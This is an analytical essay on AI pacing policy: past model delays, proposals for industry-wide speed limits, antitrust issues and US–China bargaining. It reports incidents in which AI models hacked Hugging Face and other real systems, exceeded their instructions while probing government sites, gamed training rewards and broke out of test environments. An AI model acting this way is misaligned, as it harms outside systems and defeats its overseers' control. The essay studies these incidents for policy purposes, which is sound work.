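| OpenAI's Charter | A careful rival is close to AGI | OpenAI | None |

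### Making the promise checkable

To make the lead clause checkable, Anthropic would first have to say what it is measuring. It could replace "soon" and "significant" with a single figure. For example, the clause could apply while there is at least an 80 percent chance that no other developer will cross the automated-research threshold within four months. Using the same figure to decide when the clause starts and stops applying would prevent Anthropic from easily getting out of the commitment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is working on a policy framework about the speed of AI development, where it could publish this figure.

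Somebody other than Anthropic would have to decide whether the figure had been reached, because Anthropic admits that it has missed accelerations in its own research and is therefore poorly placed to judge everybody else's. METR's work shows that outsiders can help. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on a private version of that report and other internal data, concluded that the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

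METR could make that judgement because Anthropic let it see the data. Judging a lead would require similar data from OpenAI, Google and any other close competitor, and a Chinese developer would be unlikely to share it. Whoever judged the lead would also have to work quickly. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers of its risk reports 30 days to comment, but the company's lead on Epoch's index in November lasted about a week.

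A minimum period would stop a rival's next release from ending the delay immediately. If the lead clause had applied on 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and had required a delay of at least 60 days, Anthropic would have had to wait until 8 January, more than seven weeks after OpenAI caught up. Companies are unlikely to accept that without some assurance about their rivals. They might accept a shorter minimum, as Anthropic already has with its 14-day wait, but they would also have to agree not to amend the clause during that period.

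## Occasions on which leading developers held back

Leading developers have sometimes delayed a model even when no promise clearly required it. At first, they delayed releases. In 2026, companies also began to announce pauses in training, which use up more of a capability lead than release delays do.

### Claude 1 and GPT-4

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and chose not to release it. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company feared starting an arms race and that the decision was "very commercially expensive". OpenAI started the race anyway when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei's account is of his own company's decision, more than three years later, and a small company may also have had practical reasons to wait.

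OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The GPT-4 system card, a safety report published with the model, describes eight months of safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse more harmful requests. OpenAI said it took this long partly because it was concerned that racing between developers would lower safety standards. It launched in March even though forecasters it had recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that danger further.

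No rival released a clearly comparable model for most of the following year, so OpenAI kept its lead despite delaying GPT-4. But the company as a whole had not slowed down. During the delay, it launched ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, and Microsoft was using GPT-4 in Bing five weeks before the official release.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June. In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use Claude Mythos Preview, while Anthropic built stronger safeguards against misuse. Amodei says the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

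That was mainly a commercial lead, because Anthropic's own staff could keep using Mythos to build better models. The delay gave defenders a head start on attackers, but it offered little protection if Mythos itself was misaligned. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, assessed that danger. Three days later Anthropic corrected the report to make clear that it had tried to defeat only one key component of the monitoring system.

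By October, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model. The partners had exclusive access to it for roughly half that time.

Anthropic also slowed some of its internal work that spring, as it explained months later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it discarded three days of Mythos training after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning practice tasks for about a month, because engineers were producing new ones faster than anyone could check them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks and reinstated those only after fixing them. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on most new features.

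### The pauses announced in August 2026

OpenAI's pause began in mid-July, after its models attacked Hugging Face during a test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August, a delay of about six weeks if that run stopped when the first pause began.

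OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and from one another, and to extend its monitoring. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) of the activity it covers. This is one of the few published figures for any part of the alignment tax.

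On 7 August OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework, so it delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the original release date was unclear, which makes the exact length of the delay hard to establish.

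OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a large improvement in behaviour. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects, so the pause can't explain all of the improvement.

Anthropic stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after three incidents, reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The pause also followed another incident in tests by the AI Security Institute. Anthropic also suspended some cyber evaluations and built a classifier to detect attempts to escape. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August.

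To study how flawed training tasks affect a model, Anthropic deliberately trained one on 80 tasks it could cheat on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. This is good evidence that checking training tasks is a worthwhile use of lead time, though it takes substantial resources.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that on 14 August, between the incidents and this announcement, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. If "several weeks" means at least three, Anthropic's partial pause was already under way. Both statements can be true, because the pause covered only some training, but outsiders could not have learned of it from the company's public position.

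The two companies' pauses overlapped, so neither gained much on the other. OpenAI later released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, which held the record on Epoch's index until 9 November.

### OpenAI's second pause

On 25 September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, after agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case the agents found developer keys for government data, and in another they reposted public information elsewhere. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

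After pausing training, OpenAI continued to sell models it had already finished, and it released a new one four days later, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026).

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back. Its head of safety systems told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* ("OpenAI holds back new model as safety becomes a core priority for leading companies"), reports that the model had got worse at describing its own actions accurately and at staying within what the user had authorised. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news came out.

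This is the clearest case of a safety test changing a release decision. OpenAI also gave up fairly little by holding back, because it had GPT-6.2 Astra ready by mid-November.

| Case | What the company delayed | How long | Trigger | Use of the time | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1, 2022 | Release | Some months | Fear of an arms race | Not specified | OpenAI launched ChatGPT first |
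| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Release | About 7 months after training | Misuse and racing concerns | Expert testing, retraining | No comparable public model |
| Mythos, February–June 2026 | General release, not internal use | About 4 months | Cyber capabilities | Safeguards, cyber defence | Gained part of a several-month lead, by Amodei's estimate |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Changes to training tasks, most new product features | About a month for the tasks | Flawed tasks, security worries | Repairs, better security | Effect unknown |
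| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Some training, parts of Astra's development and release | 2 weeks for some training, perhaps 6 for the largest run | Hugging Face attack, Astra's cyber capabilities | Isolation, monitoring, alignment | Anthropic also paused |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Higher-risk training, some cyber tests | Several weeks for training | Unauthorised access by Claude models | Containment, monitoring | OpenAI also paused |
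| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its latest models | No end date announced | Agents exceeding instructions | Additional safeguards | Effect unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | OpenAI released a later version in November | Worse results on safety tests | Not specified | Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | No incident | Security of weights, alignment | Too early to tell |

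### Delays with other causes

Some delays to powerful models are forced on the developer, so they don't count as spending a lead. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration of this method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Anthropic lost business because of the withdrawal, but this is not evidence of whether the company would choose to hold back, because it had no choice and disagreed with the reason.

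A company may also have no plan to release a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) describes an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better than its predecessors at many internal tasks. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to sell. Staff used it heavily, so keeping it from customers did not slow the company's research.

Other causes are harder to rule out. A company short of chips might limit a large new model to a few customers, and one with a popular product might wait for a better moment to replace it. The stated reason for holding back Mythos fits what happened next, when Fable 5 came with safeguards strict enough to send some of its work to a weaker model. A company that was only waiting for chips would have had little reason to restrict its model that way.

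The summer pauses were partly for emergency repairs. A company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's computers has to secure its systems whether it is ahead or behind. Spending a lead on safety requires a company to stop before an accident forces it to. Anthropic's November delay and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra are closer to this strategy.

### Amodei's claim

In a published reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei listed nine decisions from the year to October 2026 as evidence that Anthropic gives up revenue and commercial lead for its mission. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises both sides.

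Only one of the nine, the Mythos delay, was a decision to hold back a model. Others plausibly cost sales, such as refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies and filtering biology questions so strictly that rivals use it as a selling point. Several were political, including support for a California safety law and for export controls. The evidence for lost revenue is therefore broader than that for a lost lead, which comes mainly from Mythos, Claude 1 and the slowdowns since August. Nobody outside the company has estimated either loss.

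Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions set the developers back, though he thinks some were forced. Calvin's own list also includes moves that speed up development, such as deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip team and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. These are ordinary business, as Amodei says, but they affect the overall pace more than a delay of a few weeks. A company can give up part of its lead in one month and still spend money for years on going faster.

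*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents an older allegation that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of capabilities, and later released models that it described as doing so. This criticism does not refute Amodei's claim about individual sacrifices, but that claim does not show that Anthropic has slowed the race overall. In February, Amodei told an interviewer that the company was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold, and called the pressure of surviving while keeping its values "just incredible" (Fortune, 2026).

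### Shortened testing

OpenAI did not follow its own precedent for long. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* that the company had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch was stressful.

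The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) that some testers now had only days to test models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. This is probably true of routine checks, but automation would not help with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Both reports rely heavily on unnamed sources.

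Speed can also overwhelm safety checks that nobody has deliberately shortened. Anthropic, for example, reports that it had a backlog of unchecked training tasks and that reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from its automated monitors. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models in training had access for months to what was in effect a shared message board, and that the company detected this only after the Hugging Face attack.

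A weaker example is Anthropic's decision to release Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the AI Security Institute for testing, reported in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Weeks earlier, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, 17 of them involving the previous Mythos. The decision removed an outside check that had recently proved useful, but it is not evidence that Anthropic acted because of competition.

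### Higher stakes

The 2026 cases show that a company can stop some of its training for weeks, move engineers to safety work and stay at or near the front of the field.

But companies choose which decisions to publicise, and nobody outside them knows how many occasions called for caution. Nine delays would be an impressive record out of ten such occasions and a poor one out of a hundred.

The incentives also favoured caution more than usual. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes them as competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers. More than 1,100 AI company employees had just signed a letter on pacing AI development. Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A company would have less to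 gain from caution if a rival were about to automate AI research and the company's own staff wanted to do it first.

Most of the training pauses followed break-ins or other unauthorised actions that the companies could not plausibly deny. If a model hid its misalignment, there would be no such incident, and the company would have to stop based on ambiguous test results. The pauses with known lengths lasted about six weeks or less, whereas Greenblatt's Plan C would use a lead of two to nine months.

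Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the August pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. A stronger test would be a delay that a company announces in advance, without an accident prompting it, and extends while a rival is gaining on it. Anthropic's November delay meets the first two conditions and may run beyond January, but the company has not published what safety progress would end it. Its rivals are still advancing. Constantin reports that the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap.

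## How several leading firms could spend a shared lead

In late 2026 the United States was months ahead of China, but its two leading companies were roughly level, so neither could spend the national lead alone. Suppose three American companies are level with one another and six months ahead of China. If one pauses for three months, it falls three months behind the other two. The country stays six months ahead because the others carry on, but the pause makes only one company's models safer. If all three pause for three months, they stay level with one another. The national lead shrinks by three months at most, and by less if Chinese developers slow down without new American models to copy.

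Spending a shared lead therefore takes a rule that binds every leading company, and a way to check that they all obey it. Many people who work at these companies seem to agree. In July 2026 employees of several leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. By IFP's count, more than 1,300 people had signed the letter.

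The letter calls for the ability to slow down, but it doesn't call for a slowdown or propose a speed. IFP points out that the letter doesn't specifically justify its premises that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that the option of pacing is a good response. IFP also considers "pacing" vague enough to cover many different policies.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

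The companies could write a common rule themselves, but American competition law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly limits what customers get for their money, much as an agreement to limit output would.

Amodei acknowledged the difficulty when he called for industry-wide pacing on 12 September. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according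 to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

On 18 September four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, whose chatbots they pay for. They want an injunction and triple damages. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, his rivals' replies as acceptance, and the talk of a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

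Publicly saying that a slowdown would be good is not the same as agreeing to one, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November. But even a weak antitrust case can make companies wary of discussing with one another how fast they develop AI.

The government has shown little interest in a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

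Most of the competition experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many would welcome official guidance. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in a business review letter whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. One contributor, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 *Professional Engineers* decision, doubted that officials may weigh safety against lost competition at all. In that case, the Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as protecting public safety. Companies that agreed on a slower pace would need a similar defence.

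Guidance could therefore help more with shared tests and incident reports than with a common limit on development speed. If Congress set the limit, the companies would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement with one another.

### Four rules the government could set

The AI Futures Project published what it calls tentative proposals for such rules in August, shortly after the open letter. It thinks the government could impose a basic version immediately, but that preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective.

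The simplest option is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, including unreleased ones. Regulators could enforce it by requiring companies to either use all their computing power to serve outside customers or leave it idle. Auditors would then only need to look for any other use of the chips. A company that saw the halt coming could generate training data beforehand and store it. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. The group regards a halt as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume.

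Under the proposed compute floors, a company would devote at least 70 percent of its computing power to outside customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research or safety non-profits, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The racing company in Larsen and Dean's example used 64 percent for capability research, so its share would fall by a factor of about 13. The AI Futures Project assumes that some of the safety work would also improve capabilities, by as much as using another 5 percent of compute for capability research would, which makes the effective cut about sixfold.

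Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check that computing power reported as serving customers was actually used for that. The company could cheat by having an outside firm generate training data with the company's models and then buying the data back, or by training on records of customers' use. The group would ban both, and thinks harsh penalties, interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to enforce the ban.

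For the safety floor, auditors would check whether the company had published the work, rather than judging its purpose. The group would start the floor at about 5 percent, low enough that spending all of it on capabilities would do little harm. It would raise the floor to 25 percent once the publication rules were working.

Instead of the compute floors, the government could bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. The public would then get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it, the reverse of what happened with Mythos. The rule has more effect the faster AI is improving itself, so people who doubt that this will happen rapidly would lose little by accepting it.

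To enforce the nine-month rule, auditors would have to decide whether a model was helping with AI research. That is easy if the model is designing a training run, but much harder if it is fixing general-purpose software. Exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would be useful, but companies could disguise capability work as any of them. The nine months would also have to restart whenever a company retrained an old model. Otherwise, the company could use a new model's outputs to bring the old one up to date.

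The last option is a cap on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk each company's operations will pose over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require every company to stay below a limit, such as the group's example of 1 percent a month. A company could then go faster if it made its systems safer. Competitors would also have a reason to adopt a safer kind of AI together, even one ten times less efficient. If a company caught a model trying to pass its aims on to its successor, the company could lower its risk by withdrawing the model, whereas a speed limit would give it no reason to do so.

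The AI Futures Project considers the cap the best of the four options if the government runs it well. But companies would press the assessors for lower figures, and a hostile government could use the assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. Even without pressure, assessors might disagree widely. *AI 2040* gives its six authors' estimates of the risk of a takeover under the same plan, and they range from 20 to 70 percent. The compute floors are cruder but look like a better place to start, because auditors can count chips.

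### Amodei's three steps and the White House accord

All these rules depend on outsiders who can see what a company is doing. In the first step of Amodei's September plan, every frontier company would take in embedded evaluators to check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and he committed Anthropic to it without waiting for others. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. In the third, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

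A government-backed agreement followed within weeks, but it set no pace. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Musk. It calls for four layers of control:

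- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The four layers don't limit how fast a company may improve its models or how soon it may use a new one for research, so a company could comply with all of them and still develop AI as fast as it can. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

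Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and the president's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's outside auditors could become useful for pacing if they had enough access to see how companies use their computing power.

### The November outline for legislation

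Amodei proposed five principles for a law on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
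- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, for instance by making companies wait before a much more capable model helps to build the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The outline goes well beyond the accord because it covers models that a company uses only internally, which matter most if AI research becomes automated. Only its last principle would have firms spend a shared lead, and Amodei does not put a number on it. He does give a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. The waiting period is the same kind of rule as the AI Futures Project's nine-month limit, but shorter.

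| Proposal | Wait before a new model can help build others | Models covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Those that advance the frontier | Voluntary, in effect for one company |
| Amodei's outline | Perhaps 60 to 90 days | Those with significantly greater capabilities | Proposed law |
| AI Futures Project | About 9 months | All | Proposed law |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could grow over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He had earlier compared the race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop the car. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once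 self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter because companies could continue their research with older models during each wait.

A law requiring a wait would also have to define a new model carefully. Otherwise, a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none "significantly" greater than the last. If the wait began only when training ended, researchers might use an unfinished version before then. Embedded evaluators could probably spot both tricks, but only if they had access to unfinished models.

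Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate on safety.

### The objection about China

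A rule that slows only American companies might let China take the lead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win the race either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight models that others build on. Leavy thinks Amodei's September plan threatens both. Developers around the world already rely on Chinese open-weight models, and he cites three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months. Amodei wants a model's owner to be able to withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw a model that others have downloaded.

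The AI Futures Project responds to the concern that China could reach superintelligence first by arguing that US limits on the pace of AI development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. If China came close to overtaking the United States, the US could lift the limits and speed up again. China might also choose to slow down, and if it didn't, American regulators would still gain experience that could help with a later agreement.

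This is a good answer as long as the lead is several months and the government can tell how much of it is left. Speeding up again would be harder than it sounds, because officials would have to notice the danger in time from what they know of China's unreleased models. The compute floors would also give distillers more chances to copy existing models, because they would push companies to serve more customers.

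Amodei would therefore combine domestic limits with strong export controls, better security and action against distillation. IFP similarly wants policies that do not systematically disadvantage cautious countries and companies.

Leavy's point about open-weight models is harder to answer. A limit on speed need not stop American companies from releasing older models openly, but a requirement that owners be able to withdraw their models would. Legislators could mostly avoid this problem by limiting the requirement to models with dangerous capabilities, though the best open-weight models may soon have such capabilities.

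### Rules that suit the leaders

Ferguson suspected that the companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, whereas Amodei described a narrow waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". One of the Chamber's contributors recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition.

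In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that an unrestrained race is dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning it and was preparing to sell shares, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's September essay gives critics some support, because he promises in it that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the leading company would stay ahead if every company slowed down equally.

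Amodei says he agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company that defects can endanger the public. His November outline would let the government block Anthropic's own models, which would be an odd request if he only wanted to protect the company's position. Trump has wondered why the companies would ask for rules he thinks could bankrupt them. None of this rules out self-interest, because a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that hurts its competitors more.

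You can tell more about whom a rule favours from its details than from its sponsors' motives. A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier restricts the leaders and lets others catch up. Compulsory testing costs a small company a larger share of its budget than a large one. If the 70 percent floor applied to everyone, a new company with no customers yet could not meet it. The AI Futures Project intends the floor for frontier companies, so the law would have to define that group by what a company's models can do. A newcomer could then build and train freely until its models became as dangerous as those of the companies already under the rule.

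## Using a lead to bring developers who are behind into agreements

A law that slowed every American company would still leave Chinese developers free to carry on. If the United States could persuade them to slow down too, it would not have to fit its safety work into a lead of a few months. The country that is ahead can offer a share of the benefits of its AI, access to its models or chips, or its own restraint, and it can threaten to race on or to withhold chips. The country that is behind has reason to accept if the deal is worth more to it than continuing to race.

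### A worked example

Suppose that a race carries a 40 percent chance of a disaster that ruins both sides. If there is no disaster, the leader wins 80 percent of the time and the follower 20 percent, and the loser gets nothing. As a share of the prize, racing is worth

leader: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

follower: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

An agreement to go more slowly cuts the chance of disaster to 10 percent, which leaves an expected 0.9 to divide. Racing is worth 0.6 to the two sides together, so the agreement adds 0.3. If they split that gain equally, the leader gets 0.63 and the follower 0.27.

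Other divisions would also work. Both sides do better than racing if the deal gives the follower more than 13 percent of the prize and the leader more than 53 percent. That leaves a wide range of possible deals, though each side might still hold out for better terms until it is too late.

The example assumes that the sides can divide the prize. That is realistic for income, medicines and access to models, but less so for military power, which is worth most to a country when its rival lacks it.

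### When the follower can't rely on the deal

Suppose the leader could keep racing in secret while the follower kept the deal. The leader would win unless there was a disaster, which would have a 20 percent chance of happening because only one side would be rushing. Cheating would therefore be worth 0.8 to the leader, compared with 0.63 for keeping the deal, and the follower would get nothing. A follower that can't check what the leader is doing should therefore expect it to cheat. Offering the leader more doesn't help, because a deal worth 0.8 to the leader leaves only 0.1 for the follower, which can get 0.12 by racing.

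Inspections can save the deal even if they sometimes miss cheating. If they catch it with probability d, and both sides then go back to racing, cheating is worth

0.48d + 0.8(1 − d)

to the leader. That is less than 0.63 once d is above about 53 percent. The follower may be tempted to cheat as well, so the inspections have to cover both sides.

Inspections don't help if the leader can break the deal openly without serious consequences. Suppose the leader will be so far ahead in a few years that the follower could never catch up. If the leader would then gain more by leaving the agreement than by staying, a follower that expects this will refuse to sign, even though both would gain from a deal that lasted. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon used it in 1995 to help explain why countries fight wars that leave both sides worse off.

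There are partial remedies. The leader can hand over some of the benefits early, so that the follower does not have to rely on later promises. The agreement can also stop the gap from growing, or it can penalize leaving. The proposal to destroy newer computing power if Plan A collapses would do the latter.

### Four strategies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its adversaries would become isolated, until their best option was to stop competing in return for the benefits.

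Aschenbrenner had suggested similar timing that June. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for rules on safety and proliferation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it unclear how this would work. China would have to refrain from attacking while it fell behind, and then either give in to pressure or lose a conflict that did no more harm than the United States could accept. They also doubt that the present American government would make safety a priority after winning.

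The worked example points to another weakness. The follower can't enforce a deal made after it has lost its chance of winning, so the leader's promises are least credible when they are made. A follower that expects this has a motive to act earlier, by racing harder or by sabotage.

In his September 2026 plan, Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety now, while "holding the line on export controls". He had previously put negotiation last. The United States would negotiate with a lead of months instead of overwhelming superiority, so China would still have something to give up by agreeing.

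Plan A in *AI 2040* depends on restraint by both countries. Without it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 instead of 2040. There would still be plenty to share in the meantime, since the scenario's economic model has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, despite severe negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. One reader replied that the plan assumes political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the danger by 2028, and that most politicians currently treat AI and China as separate issues.

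*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on deterrence. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any country that seeks AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A rival could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, it could attack power supplies or the data centres themselves. The authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already roughly describes the situation. To keep deterrence stable, they suggest that countries build data centres away from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

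The threat of sabotage gives the follower a way to bargain even if it has little chance of winning, because it makes racing worth less to the leader. But the threat has to be credible. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would stop a project, and find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, but by then there might be little time to make threats and wait for an answer. AI systems are also harder to count than missiles, so the two sides may disagree about whether anyone has crossed the line.

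| Strategy | What the follower gets | Pressure on the follower | When the deal comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | A share of AI's benefits | Military superiority, chip controls | After the coalition is far ahead |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Coordination on safety | Chip controls, which stay in place | While the US is months ahead |
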